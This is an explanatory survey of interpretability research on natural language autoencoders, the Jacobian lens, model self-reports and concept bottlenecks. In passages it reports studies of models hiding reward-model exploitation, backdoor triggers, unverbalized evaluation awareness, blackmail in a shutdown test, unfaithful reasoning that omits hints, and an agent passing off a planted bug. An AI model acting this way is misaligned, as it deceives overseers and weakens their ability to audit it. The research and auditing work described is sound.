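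The researchers had Haiku 4.5 extract the checkable claims from descriptions of Opus 4.6's activations and check them against the input. Claims about themes were right more often than claims about details, and false claims were usually still related to the subject. True claims were more likely to recur in the descriptions of several neighbouring tokens. Deleting a true claim made the reconstruction worse than deleting a false one did, but the effect was too noisy to show whether any single claim was true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat during training.

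*Understanding Confabulation and Rethinking Reconstruction in Activation Explanations* (Lek, Xia and colleagues, 2026) reports that in the four NLAs Anthropic released for open models, between 76 and 93% of claims either contradicted the source text or had no support in it. This standard is strict because it covers only the text up to the chosen token, so a correct guess about what comes next may count against a description. When Lek and colleagues trained their own NLAs on three open models, unsupported claims and writing defects increased as the FVE rose.

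A separate language model, given only the descriptions from these new NLAs, answered questions about the source text correctly 78 to 84% of the time. It also picked the true continuation out of ten candidates at least 96% of the time.

One of their examples suggests how a text can be mostly wrong and still informative. In the source, a singer's real name is Di'Jonn Grizzell. The description names him as Kristopher Ellis, Scott Gellell and Tracy Ellzell. All three are wrong, but together they contain much of the spelling of "Grizzell", so a reconstructor might make a better guess from all of them than from any one. This would fit the rewriting tests, in which the FVE fell substantially when Fraser-Taliente and colleagues removed contradictory claims from descriptions, although those claims could not all have been true.

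### Editing a rhyme

If a description captures something the target model uses, we should be able to change what the model does by editing the description. The researchers tried this with a couplet whose first line is "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". Opus 4.6 normally ends the second line with "rabbit", and the NLA's description at the line break already mentioned rabbits.

They changed "rabbit" to "mouse", "habit" to "house" and "carrot" to "cheese" throughout the description. The reconstructor turned the original and edited texts into activations, and the researchers took the difference, Δ. They then added it to the target's own activation at the line break:

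h → h + α‖h‖ × Δ/‖Δ‖

Here α sets the strength of the change. When α was 0.5 or more, "rabbit" no longer appeared, and "mouse" and "house" became the most common endings. The edit worked only about half the time, and some endings were odd, such as "that of a mouse in a house of a cat".

Adding a difference leaves the rest of the original activation in place, including everything the text failed to convey. A harder test is to replace the original entirely with the reconstruction from the edited text. This did not change Opus 4.6's behaviour, but it made Haiku 3.5 consistently produce "mouse" when the NLA came from the layer where earlier research had found the model planning its rhyme. The failure in Opus 4.6 therefore does not prove that the text lacked the plan. Opus 4.6 may rely more on another layer, or spread the plan over several tokens.

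### What the missing variance may contain

An FVE of 0.7 leaves 30% of the variance unexplained, but we can't tell from the FVE which of the four causes of loss are responsible. The verbalizer may miss something in the activation, English may have no words for it, 500 tokens may be too few, or the reconstructor may fail to turn adequate words into the right direction. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues raise the possibility that a model with an implanted trigger could be unable to put the trigger into words even though other techniques can detect it in the activations.

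The FVE also does not measure how important the missing part is, because squared error gives the most weight to whatever varies most, which may not be what the model's output depends on. Suppose that 99% of the variance among a model's activations reflects the subject and style of the text, and 1% reflects whether the model is about to answer yes or no. A description of only the subject and style would have an FVE of 0.99 but be useless for predicting the answer, while a description of only the answer would predict it every time with an FVE of 0.01.

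Much of the variance that an NLA explains may be of little interest, because a description can reach a high FVE partly by copying input that an auditor already has. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026), a reconstructor for the open model Qwen3-8B reached an FVE of 0.64 when given only the last 12 tokens of the original text instead of a description. An NLA whose verbalizer read the activations at 12 consecutive tokens reached about 0.8. Measured against the 12-token baseline instead of the average activation, this NLA recovers 0.16 of the remaining 0.36, or about 0.44. Its descriptions also repeated an average of 11.2 consecutive tokens from the source, compared with 2.8 for a standard NLA.

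### Identifying an activation without explaining it

Even a perfect reconstruction might leave an activation unexplained. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out that a text can let a reconstructor find the right activation without correctly stating what it does. They imagine a description with two clauses: the activation responds to words like "sorry" and "unfortunately", and the model is deciding to soften bad news.

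The reconstructor may use only the clause about words. If so, deleting the clause about bad news would not affect the score. If the clause about bad news does contribute, it raises the score by moving the reconstruction closer to the original activation. A false clause that moved the reconstruction equally far in the same direction would raise the score just as much.

Identifying one activation out of 1,000 takes only log₂ 1,000, or about 10, bits of information. A description of several hundred tokens can carry far more than that, so it can be enough to identify the right activation even if most of its claims are wrong.

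*On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested whether a released NLA's reconstructor could be used to identify the right description of an activation. The reconstructor turned each candidate description into an activation, and the test selected the description whose result was closest to the real activation. It selected the right description over descriptions from other conversations in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was an edited version containing one false claim, it selected the right description only 60.2% of the time in a sample of 35, which is not clearly better than chance given the standard error of 6.7 points.

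The sample is small, and the experiment treats the verbalizer's description as correct, though such descriptions usually contain errors. But the reader had two advantages over a human auditor. It had trained together with the verbalizer, and the experiment compared its guesses with the actual activation.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues rely on causal edits and evidence from other methods to support the descriptions, and do not claim that reconstruction proves a description true. Their strongest edit uses a prompt that tells Opus 4.6 to give a random odd number but also reveals that even numbers earn a reward. The model almost always gave an even number. The researchers changed "reward" to "penalty" in the descriptions and added the resulting difference to the model's activation at one token of the prompt. The model then gave odd numbers more often than it did after a change in a random direction.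 The edit in the poem example might only have made the word "mouse" more likely. Here the researchers changed only the word for the consequence, so they conclude that the description captured a belief that came before the choice of number.

Šekrst and Geld accept that the activation affects the choice but not that it must be a belief. Editing a representation of the instructions, or a tendency towards a certain output, could have the same effect. The behaviour is also fragile and does not seem to occur through Anthropic's public API.

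In one case from the audit of Opus 4.6, a second method supported the NLA's descriptions. A user asked the model to solve an arithmetic problem with a code tool. The researchers had rigged the tool to return 492 instead of the correct 491, and the model reported 491 without mentioning the conflict. The NLA's descriptions suggested that the model had worked out 491 beforehand and used that answer. An attribution graph, which estimates how much each feature contributed to an output, also showed features for "ends with 91" active while the model read the problem, before it called the tool.

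Both sides therefore accept NLA descriptions as hypotheses to test by other means. The objection is strongest when other means are lacking, for example when an auditor suspects a model of hiding its aims. Šekrst and Geld propose reporting the part of a description that identifies an activation separately from the part that characterises it. Researchers could then edit a characterising clause and check whether the reconstruction changes. If it doesn't, the score never supported the clause. If it does, they can use the difference between the reconstructions to test the clause on the model's behaviour.

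### Rewarding a description for what it rules out

Lek and colleagues found that the standard training can fail to reward true and informative statements. Suppose an activation is equally likely to point right, left, up or down. The description "horizontal" rules out two of the four directions, which is worth one bit. But right and left average to zero, and so do all four directions together. If the guess must have length 1, the lowest error that a reconstructor can expect is

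2 − 2‖μ‖

where μ is the average of the activations that fit the description. In this example μ is zero and the error is 2, with or without the word "horizontal". The verbalizer earns nothing for including it.

In their alternative, Flow-NLA, the reconstructor receives the description and a noisy copy of the activation, and must remove the noise. If the noisy copy lies halfway between right and up, the reconstructor can use the word "horizontal" to choose right. The verbalizer is therefore rewarded for ruling out possibilities, even when the average of those that remain is the same. The table compares the two methods on three open models.

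| Target model | Unsupported or false claims, standard NLA | Unsupported or false claims, Flow-NLA | Accuracy on questions about the text, standard NLA | Accuracy on questions about the text, Flow-NLA |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 83.7% | 71.9% | 79.7% | 80.3% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 77.8% | 60.8% | 84.2% | 83.8% |
| Apertus-v1.5-8B | 81.3% | 72.8% | 77.5% | 78.4% |

Flow-NLA's descriptions were about as informative and contained fewer false claims, but most of their claims still lacked support. Its reward favours text that helps predict the activation, and such text can be false.

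Bazzani and Mossing rewarded accuracy directly by having a language model judge the claims in the descriptions. When they did this throughout training, the descriptions became vaguer, presumably because a vague claim is harder to get wrong. Using the judge only for the last 50 rounds made the claims substantially more accurate with little increase in vagueness.

The warm start also affects the result. According to Lek and colleagues, *How Robust Are Natural Language Autoencoders to Initialization?* (Zhang and Turner, 2026) found that NLAs with different starting points reconstructed activations about equally well but produced descriptions that differed in plausibility. Two texts can therefore have the same FVE and give a reader different accounts of the same activation.

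### Knowledge that a model does not state when asked

An NLA would be especially useful if it put into words information that the target model encodes but does not report. Bazzani and Mossing looked for such information in Qwen3-8B. They chose three facts that help predict a text's next words but that the model probably wasn't trained to state: a blogger's age group, the period a book dates from, and the native language of a person writing in English. They removed documents that gave the answer away.

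Qwen3-8B then answered questions about these facts in 32 wordings. It was given either the document or NLA descriptions of its own activations at a few random points in the document. For almost every wording, it answered more accurately from the descriptions. The model could evidently use the information once it was in words, so asking it about the document had not brought out everything its processing contained. The verbalizer may have added its own inferences, since it is a full language model. A more capable model, Claude Opus 4.8, was much more accurate than Qwen3-8B when it read the documents themselves, which leaves less for an NLA to add.

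Other information was harder to recover. In one test, a mark appeared beside the correct answer in 30 multiple-choice questions and beside a wrong answer in the next one. When Qwen3-8B got that last question wrong, the researchers asked it again without the mark to find out whether the mark had misled it. They then tested whether a judge could tell this from the NLA's description. Scores did not improve after the first 100 rounds of training, and changing the NLA's design did not raise them. The judge needs to know how the model would behave on a different input, one without the mark, and a single activation may contain little information about that. Bazzani and Mossing cite a study by Adam Karvonen and colleagues in which NLAs gave no advantage over reading the transcript for predicting whether editing a prompt would change a model's behaviour. The recovered share for that task is therefore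 about zero for a reader who already has the transcript.

Reconstruction training can also remove information from the text. During the first 100 rounds, descriptions became better at conveying a book's period and at naming plausible methods for solving a mathematics problem. They then became worse at both while reconstruction kept improving, perhaps because the verbalizer replaced this information with details that reduced the error more. How reliably the text reveals other information can depend on the layer. On six versions of Qwen3-8B, each trained to keep a particular word secret, the NLA revealed the word more reliably from an earlier layer than from the layer it was trained on.

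It is less clear how well an NLA works on a model that has changed since the NLA was trained. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report good transfer between fine-tuned versions of a model but say they did not study it carefully. They did test whether an NLA trained on ordinary text could reveal something unusual that a model had learned. They used a version of Haiku 3.5 that had been trained on documents about a fictional Oxford study of flaws in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. This version of Haiku had then learned to exploit those flaws and hide that it was doing so.

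In Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), an automated auditor had to discover this motive without access to the model's training data. It succeeded 12 to 15% of the time with an NLA and less than 3% of the time without one. Some of the NLA's descriptions named the Oxford study, which did not appear in the text used to train the NLA. But the verbalizer had started as a copy of the altered model, so its weights already contained this knowledge. The descriptions may have drawn on those weights as well as on the activation.

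### The audit of Claude Opus 4.6

Anthropic used NLAs to examine Opus 4.6 before releasing it. Early versions of the model sometimes answered English questions in another language. In one conversation where the model answered in Russian, the NLA's descriptions referred to Russian even before the word "vodka", the first plausible clue. When the researchers replaced "vodka" with "champagne", the model still answered in Russian. These results led them to suspect that, in some training examples, someone had translated the question into English but left the answer in the original language. They searched the training data and found such examples.

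No comparable record exists for evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. This matters because a model may behave differently in a test than in real use. The awareness is unverbalized if the model never mentions it in its output. In one safety test, Opus 4.6 had a chance to blackmail an engineer who was about to shut it down. It declined, and its written reasoning did not mention a test. An NLA description of one of its activations included the sentence "This feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me."

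To measure this more widely, the researchers generated descriptions at 50 random tokens in the model's responses in each transcript. They flagged the transcript if a language model judged that any of the 50 descriptions showed evaluation awareness. Anthropic reports that this flagged 16% of transcripts from a test of destructive behaviour while coding, 26% from SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, and less than 1% from ordinary use of its chat service. The rate was above 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those the model never mentioned a test in its output.

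Flagging a whole transcript when only one of its descriptions is flagged makes false alarms more likely. If the judge wrongly flagged one description in 1,000, about 5% of transcripts with 50 descriptions each would have at least one false alarm (1 − 0.999⁵⁰). The method flagged two of 50 transcripts from Anthropic's coding tool, and both were conversations about designing evaluations. A description can therefore mention evaluations because the conversation is about them.

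The researchers also tried to change the model's awareness by shifting its activations towards or away from a direction associated with being tested, and the measured rate rose and fell accordingly. Rewriting test questions to look more like real requests lowered the rate or left it unchanged on all eleven evaluations, though some differences were small enough to be noise. These results are good evidence that the descriptions track some difference between tests and ordinary use. Šekrst and Geld object that an activation representing artificial wording or a benchmark's format would behave the same way. A mention of testing is a reason to investigate further, but it does not establish that the model believed it was being tested.

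A description that does not mention testing is even harder to interpret. In the blackmail evaluation, the NLA detected awareness of being tested less often than the model expressed it in its own output. This is partly because the responses ran to thousands of tokens and the researchers sampled only 50. If the relevant passage took up 30 tokens out of 3,000, a random sample of 50 would miss it about 60% of the time. But sampling cannot be the whole explanation, because the descriptions did not mention testing even at tokens right next to the places where the model had written that it might be in a test.

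## What a language model can report about its own processing

An NLA uses a second model to put activations into words. Asking the target model how it reached an answer would be simpler, but its account may be wrong. *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025) gives an example, comparing a model's explanation of a sum with a trace of the calculation.

### How Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59

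Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model that Anthropic released in 2024, correctly answers 95 when asked to add 36 and 59. The researchers used an attribution graph to see which features contributed to the answer and found two parallel paths. One path uses the rough size of each number to estimate a sum near 92. The other uses only the last digits. In that path, a feature for "a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9" activates a feature for "the sum ends in 5". Later layers combine the two results. An estimate within four of the true sum is close enough, because 95 is the only number from 88 to 96 that ends in 5.

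When the researchers asked how it had got the answer, the model described the method taught in school: adding 6 and 9 to get 15, carrying the 1, and adding it to 3 and 5. This description is right about the last digits, which both methods add, but wrong about the tens digit.

As with the modular addition network, a reader can predict the sums without knowing the method. But a reader who believed the model's explanation would be wrong about the effect of changing the model. For example, disabling the size estimate should make the tens digit unreliable without affecting the last digit, but the school method includes no size estimate.

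A few sentences of ordinary English can describe how the model adds, so neither vocabulary nor length accounts for the error in its explanation. The model seems to lack access to how it adds. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that training on correct answers produced the circuits that add, while the model learned to explain addition from people's written explanations. If so, its answer is like the reports that Nisbett and Wilson collected, which outsiders could have guessed.

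One example can't show how common such errors are. The question is also ambiguous, since "how did you get that?" can be a request for a justification, and carrying the 1 does justify the answer. The trace is also incomplete. An attribution graph describes a substitute model built from features, and the researchers found the graphs satisfying for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

Later work supports the trace more than any general claim about self-reports. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (2026) looked for the same kinds of feature in Llama 3.1 8B, an open model from Meta, using all 10,000 sums of two numbers from 0 to 99. The activity of some individual neurons varied with the last digit of the sum, and that of others with its tens digit. Other neurons tracked the sum's remainder after division by another number, such as 2, much as the modular addition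 network works with remainders.

Longer sums may work differently. *The Shape of Addition* (2026) examined open models as they added three numbers of ten or twelve digits. The sum of the digits in a column and a quantity that reflects the incoming carry could first be read from the activations at the same layer. Of 705 errors that one model made at a single digit position, 657 were off by one, as a wrong carry would cause. For such a model, "I carried the 1" would be closer to the truth, although the model seems to work out the column and the carry together. The same sentence can therefore be fairly accurate for one model but not for another, and a reader can't tell from the wording whether it is accurate.

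### Finding the words a model is ready to use

A more general question is which of its contents a model can report at all. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) looked for activations that make the model likely to use a certain word, either immediately or later. Their method, the Jacobian lens, has three steps.

1. For one layer, the researchers calculate how a small change to the activation at a token would change the model's final activations, at that token and at every later one.
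2. They average the result over many tokens in a thousand passages of ordinary text, which gives one matrix per layer:

J = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_t, with t′ ≥ t

3. They multiply any activation h from that layer by J and convert the product into scores for vocabulary tokens, as the model itself does at its last layer:

lens(h) = softmax(W × norm(Jh))

Here norm rescales the numbers, W is the matrix that turns a final activation into a score for each token, and softmax turns the scores into probabilities. The readout consists of the tokens with the highest scores. Averaging over unrelated passages separates a general readiness to use a word from an effect in only one context.

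An older method, the logit lens, leaves out J and treats every layer as if it were the last. *J-Space* (2026) compares it with the Jacobian lens on the prompt "the animal that spins webs has", using Gemma 3 4B, a Google model with 34 layers. The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26. The Jacobian lens shows "spiders" at layer 21 and ranks it first from layers 22 to 24.

Each token in the vocabulary has its own direction in activation space. Because there are more tokens than numbers in an activation, unrestricted combinations of these directions could reproduce any activation, which would make the idea uninformative. Gurnee and colleagues therefore allow only a few directions at a time, usually no more than 25, and only with positive weights. They call the set of activations they can build this way the J-space. The J-space component of an activation is the point in that set closest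 to it.

This component is small. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it never explained more than 10% of the variance beyond what the same number of random directions did. *J-Space* warns against reading this figure as a share of the model's dimensions or an amount of information. Readable content appeared only in the middle layers, from about a third of the way through the model until shortly before the output.

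### Exchanging one word for another

A word in the readout could be a by-product that the model never uses. To test this, the researchers exchanged one concept for another inside the activation:

h → h + V(σ(c) − c)

V contains the directions of the two tokens, c contains their strengths in the activation h, and σ swaps those strengths. If "spider" has strength 6 and "ant" has strength 1, the swap gives "spider" 1 and "ant" 6 and leaves the rest of the activation unchanged.

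Sonnet 4.5 answers 8 when asked how many legs the animal that spins webs has. When researchers replaced the model's internal representation of "spider" with that of "ant", it answered 6, although neither animal's name appears in the question or the answer. Across 50 questions that required a similar unstated step, this kind of swap produced the intended new answer 70% of the time in Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5, and 54% of the time in the smaller Haiku 4.5.

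The researchers also represented concepts without the lens, by averaging activations from prompts that mentioned or implied each concept. They split each representation into its J-space component and the remainder, then swapped one part at a time. In one test, the model had to think of an item in a category, such as a sport, and name it. In the other, it had to answer a question that required an unspoken step.

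| Part exchanged | New item among the model's top five answers | Answer to the two-step question changed as intended |
|---|---:|---:|
| Token directions from the lens | 88% | 60% |
| J-space component | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the relevant J-space strengths held fixed | 0% | 6% |

The J-space component had these effects although it held only 6 to 7% of the variance in the naming test and roughly 10 to 15% in the other test. The naming result partly follows from the method, because the lens selects directions by their effect on the model's words. The two-step questions are stronger evidence, since exchanging "spider" for "ant" changes the model's answer, a number that neither word names. This exchange also worked at earlier layers than exchanging the answers directly, so the direction for "spider" was probably not just encoding the answer "8".

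In another test, the researchers told the model that they might have inserted a thought into its activations, then added the direction for a word such as "lightning" while it read the question. The model named the inserted word in most trials when asked what the thought was about. Some attention heads, the parts of a model that move information between tokens, pass on J-space content especially strongly. Switching off the 1% of heads that did this most strongly cut the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while switching off random heads did not reduce it. The researchers had started the model's reply with a claim that it had detected a thought, so the test does not show whether the model would have noticed an inserted concept on its own.

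### What the model does without the J-space

A fact that a model uses in one task can play no part in another. Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish and replaced "Spanish" with "French". The model then said French when asked to name the language, and gave Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author who wrote in it. But it continued the passage in fluent Spanish and still detected when a French sentence interrupted the text. The pattern held across eight passages.

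Line length is a clearer case of a model using knowledge that it doesn't have ready to report. When a language model continues a text with lines of fixed width, it tracks the number of characters in the current line so that it can start a new one at the right place. No numbers appeared in the lens while Sonnet 4.5 did this, and swapping numbers in the forties for numbers in the sixties didn't move the line break. Asking the model for the length of a line brought the count into the J-space. Numbers then appeared in the lens, and the same swap changed the model's answer from 46 to 65.

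Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) tested a wider range of tasks by removing the ten strongest J-space directions at every token across a band of layers, sparing tokens that the model was about to output. Performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. It fell nearly to zero on multi-step reasoning, and the model's summaries and rhyming poetry became worse than those of a much smaller, intact model. The division between these tasks isn't perfectly clean, since removing more directions or using later layers can also make the text incoherent.

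This suggests a reason for the mistaken account of addition. In Opus 4.5, the prompt "(4 + 17) * 2 + 7" brings up 21, then 42, then 49 in the lens, in the order the calculation requires. A model in this state has the result of each step ready to report, but it may have nothing ready about how it got 21 from 4 and 17. That part may run automatically, as counting characters does.

The evidence is weaker for numbers than for other concepts. The researchers also tested whether a single swap, such as "France" for "China", would change the model's answers to several questions about the same thing. It did so in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the swap was made at double strength. Swaps worked best for countries and poorly for number words. The model may calculate with small numbers outside the J-space, or its representation of a number may not match the direction for the corresponding word.

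The neuroscientists Dehaene and Naccache argue in *Does Claude possess a conscious global workspace?* that human introspection is largely limited to slow, step-by-step thinking. They see the addition example as a sign of a similar limit in language models, but add that it is not yet well enough documented. Their commentary grew out of several rounds of discussion with the Anthropic team, which ran some new experiments in response, so it is not an independent check of the results.

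They also doubted that the J-space holds 25 separate ideas, because several of its words can describe one object or scene. A later experiment supports this doubt. When Sonnet 4.5 read a long list of unrelated words, only about six of the words it had already read were present at any point, and only one or two in a single layer. When it read a list of animals, almost all the animals on the list were present after the first few, including ones it had not reached yet. The lens was evidently showing the idea of animals through many animal names.

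### Concepts longer than one token

The Jacobian lens can show a concept's full name only if that name is a single item in the model's vocabulary. "Blackmail" shows up as "black" and "photosynthesis" as "phot", so a reader has to guess the rest. The limit comes from the vocabulary, since English has words for both concepts.

Gurnee and colleagues tried two extensions, the template lens and the oracle lens. The template lens covers about 12,700 common words. For each word, it averages the model's activations at the end of passages that lead up to that word, then adjusts the average to bring out what distinguishes it from other words. It found "blackmail" and "photosynthesis" as whole words, but someone has to choose the word list in advance. The oracle lens trains another model to propose short phrases. In Haiku 4.5, these phrases explained an average of 31% of the variance in rescaled activations.

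In *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, Gong, Huang and Wang (2026) present Concept Lens, which needs neither the fixed list nor the extra training. The model completes promising first tokens, such as "black", with the source text in view, which may give "black hole". It then reads each candidate in a fixed prompt, followed by an unrelated sentence. The researchers record the model's activations on that sentence and compare their direction with that of the original activation, after adjusting for the difference between layers.

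The researchers tested this in five open models on 2,400 sentences that hinted at a concept without naming it. The right concept was among the top ten readouts 36.6% of the time when the Jacobian lens supplied the first tokens, and 54.5% with a related lens. With the template lens, the figure was 21.7%. When the researchers added the right concept to the candidates, it reached the top ten 80 to 99% of the time. Most failures therefore occurred because the right phrase was missing from the candidates, not because it didn't match the activation.

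Such phrases can reveal things that an answer omits. In one example, a model gave the same answer to two puzzles, "Noor is the youngest", though one of the puzzles contradicted itself. The Concept Lens found "contradiction between the statements" for that puzzle and "youngest person" for the other. Since the model can see the puzzle when it proposes candidates, a good phrase may come from rereading the text rather than from the activation. Comparing the candidates with the original activation helps guard against this.

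A lens that shows longer phrases still produces a list. A reader can't tell from the words "spider", "legs" and "eight" alone how they are related. If a lens showed both "92" and "5" while a model added 36 and 59, the reader would still have to work out that 92 was an estimate of the sum and 5 was its last digit.

### Reports on behaviour that training put there

Attribution graphs and lenses are approximate, so when a model's report conflicts with one of them, the method may be wrong rather than the report. Some researchers avoid this problem by training a model to behave in a known way and then asking it what it does.

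*Can Language Models Explain Their Own Classification Behavior?* (Sherburn, Chughtai and Evans, 2024) describes an early test of such reports. Models classified texts by simple rules, such as whether the text contained a certain word, and were then asked for the rule. GPT-3 completely failed to state seven of the ten rules, even after further training on correct explanations. GPT-4 did much better. The rules were short and used ordinary words, so GPT-3's failure shows that a model can use rule-like knowledge it can't state. The successes are harder to interpret because, in part of the study, the models were shown labelled examples from which anyone might have worked out the rule.

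In *Tell me about yourself* (2025), Betley, Bao and colleagues fine-tuned GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, on choices that always favoured the riskier option, with no text describing the pattern. When they then asked the model about itself, without examples in the prompt, it described its attitude to risk with words such as "bold". Another version, trained to write code with security flaws, described its code as insecure.

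A taste for risk is a matter of degree, so these models could report on graded knowledge, but only in broad terms. A reader can't learn from the word "bold" how large a gamble the model would accept, or at what odds. In the same study, the researchers trained some models to follow a rule of behaving unusually only when a certain trigger appeared in the prompt. These models could sometimes report that their behaviour depended on a trigger but could not, by default, state what it was. A trigger is easy to write down, so they failed because they lacked access to it.

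The researchers link the failure to the direction of the training examples, which led from the trigger to the behaviour. Language models often cannot reverse an association they have learned in one direction, and adding reversed examples to the training data helped. A short rule is easy to communicate once someone has stated it, but it isn't easier for the model to find because it is short.

Plunkett, Morris and colleagues (2025) asked for more detail about graded knowledge in *Self-Interpretability*. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and a smaller version to choose between pairs of homes, loans, holidays and other options, each described by several attributes. Behind the choices was a weighted sum:

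score = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_n x_n

Each x is the value of an attribute, such as the amount of natural light, and each w is its weight. The researchers drew the weights at random and showed the models only the resulting choices. A model that guessed what people usually want in a home would therefore do no better than chance at reporting the weights. The models' reported weights correlated with the real ones at about 0.5. After the researchers trained the models on correct reports about some kinds of choice, the correlation for other kinds rose to about 0.75.

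A rough calculation turns these correlations into recovered shares. Suppose that a reader chooses between options by using the reported weights, that the attributes vary independently and by similar amounts, that the scores follow a normal distribution and that the model always follows its real weights. If r is the correlation between the two sets of scores, the reader agrees with the model in this fraction of cases:

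agreement = 1 − arccos(r) / π

Agreement is 67% when r is 0.5 and 77% when r is 0.75. Guessing gives 50%, so the recovered shares are about 0.33 and 0.54. The reports convey a useful part of the graded knowledge but leave out much of it, even though a few numbers would be enough to specify each set of weights completely.

An accurate report doesn't show how the model produced it. The model might draw on whatever drives its choices, or it might imagine some choices and summarise them as an observer would. One test is whether another model can predict its behaviour just as well. Song, Hu and Mahowald (2025) applied this test to 21 open models in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*. They asked the models about grammar and likely next words, then compared the answers with the probabilities the models assigned to the text. A model's answers predicted its own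 probabilities no better than they predicted those of a very similar model, so there was no sign that models had special access to their own probabilities.

Training can teach a language model to describe some of its own processing. In *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2025) trained models on tens of thousands of explanations obtained by other methods. The models learned to describe what a feature represents, predict the effect of replacing an activation, and identify which input words had affected the output, and could do so to some extent for new cases. A model trained to explain itself generally did better than a different model trained to explain it, even when the other model was more capable.

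Most of these targets are closer to rules than to Plunkett's weights. A short phrase describes a feature, and a change to the input either changes the answer or doesn't. The correct answers for features were also labels, which can be as incomplete as "plural nouns".

More recent work suggests that training a model to report can change what it reports on. Gurnee and colleagues added a question to unfinished tasks, asking Haiku 4.5 to reflect on what it was doing, and trained it to answer with ethical principles that fitted the situation. Although they trained it only on these reflections, it behaved more honestly in later tests where nobody asked it to reflect. In one test, it had to summarize progress after an agent had planted a software bug and passed it off as a discovery. The average dishonesty score fell from 0.25 to 0.07, on a scale where 1 means openly presenting the bug as real.

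When the researchers removed 176 directions for words related to ethics and reflection, the score went back up to 0.22. The original model's score stayed at 0.25 after the same removal. In a test of role-play with hidden deceptive instructions, removing such directions undid only part of the improvement and also made the original model more deceptive. What the model had learned to say seems to have affected what it did, at least in the first test. A model trained to explain itself may therefore become more accurate partly because its behaviour moves towards the explanation, which is an effect Self-CTRL was designed to produce. Its accuracy after training is then weak evidence of how much it could have reported before.

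### Reasoning written before the answer

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer, which is also a kind of report and can omit things that affected the answer. Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*. They added hints to multiple-choice questions, such as a remark that a professor favoured a certain option, and looked at cases where a model chose the suggested answer only when the hint was there. Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint in 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1 in 39%.

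A hint is about as rule-like as information can be, and the models could have mentioned it in a few words, so the low rates of mentioning hints can't be due to vocabulary or length. A model may also be able to report a hint without having learned to include it in its reasoning, so the low rates don't prove a lack of access either.

More recently, Gurnee and colleagues gave Sonnet 4.5 a version of the blackmail test and measured how often it wrote in its reasoning that the situation was a test. Words such as "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the lens early in the prompt, and the model wrote that it was in a test in 71% of runs. After the researchers removed the directions for such words, the rate fell to 3%, and attempts at blackmail rose from none in 180 runs to 13. The written remarks therefore reflected something that affected the model's behaviour, but they were missing from 29% of the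 original runs.

Models seem to omit things from their reasoning less often when they have to write it out to reach an answer. METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, changed the hint experiment in 2025 so that some hints took several steps to decode. When a hint was too complicated to use without written working, the reasoning almost always showed the model using it. Evidence from Sonnet 4.5 is consistent with this. Removing J-space directions harmed the model's performance on school mathematics problems much less when it wrote out the steps than when it had to answer at once, presumably because the text held intermediate results that the J-space would otherwise have held.

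## Classifiers that must decide through words

Researchers can build a classifier that reaches a decision only through a list of named properties. This forces it to work through words, much as METR's harder hints forced models to write out their reasoning. If the properties include all the information the task needs, the classifier should lose no accuracy. Any drop then measures what the list leaves out, but only if each property's number measures what its name suggests.

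### From photograph to attributes to species

Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, gave this design its name. One part of the model, g, turns an image x into a score for each named concept. Another part, f, computes the decision from those scores alone:

prediction = f(g(x))

One of their tasks uses CUB, a collection of 11,788 photographs of 200 bird species. The concepts are 112 yes-or-no attributes, such as whether the wing is black. A large image network scores the attributes, a single layer computes a weighted sum of those scores for each species, and the model picks the species with the highest total. Anyone can look up the weights to see how much each attribute counts towards each species.

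The researchers trained the two parts in three ways. In independent training, f learns from the correct attributes and receives g's scores only after training. In sequential training, g learns the attributes first, and f then learns from g's scores. In joint training, both parts learn together, so mistakes about the species also change how g scores the attributes. The table compares these models with a standard network that never sees the attributes.

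| Model | Species identified correctly |
|---|---:|
| Standard network | 82.5% |
| Bottleneck, joint training | 80.1% |
| Bottleneck, independent training | 76.0% |
| Bottleneck, sequential training | 75.7% |

On these figures, 112 attributes seem to convey nearly everything the standard network had learned about telling birds apart.

Some of the information a bottleneck removes may also be misleading. Koh and colleagues pasted the birds onto new backgrounds so that each species always appeared in the same kind of place during training, then changed which species went with which place for the test. The standard network identified 37.3% of the test birds correctly, and the joint bottleneck 51.8%. The standard network had relied more on the backgrounds, which the attributes do not describe.

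### A score for completeness

Yeh, Kim and colleagues (2019), in *On Completeness-aware Concept-Based Explanations in Deep Neural Networks*, apply the same idea to a network that someone has already trained. Their concepts are directions in its activation space, like the features of a sparse autoencoder, and the question is how accurate the network would be if only the strengths of those directions got through:

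completeness = (A_concepts − A_chance) / (A_model − A_chance)

A_concepts is the best accuracy possible from the concept scores, A_model is the full network's accuracy and A_chance is the accuracy from guessing. If A_model is 90%, A_concepts is 82% and A_chance is 10%, completeness is 0.72 / 0.80, or 0.9. Completeness is the recovered share for a reader who starts by guessing. On this scale, the joint bird model reaches 0.97 and the sequential one 0.92.

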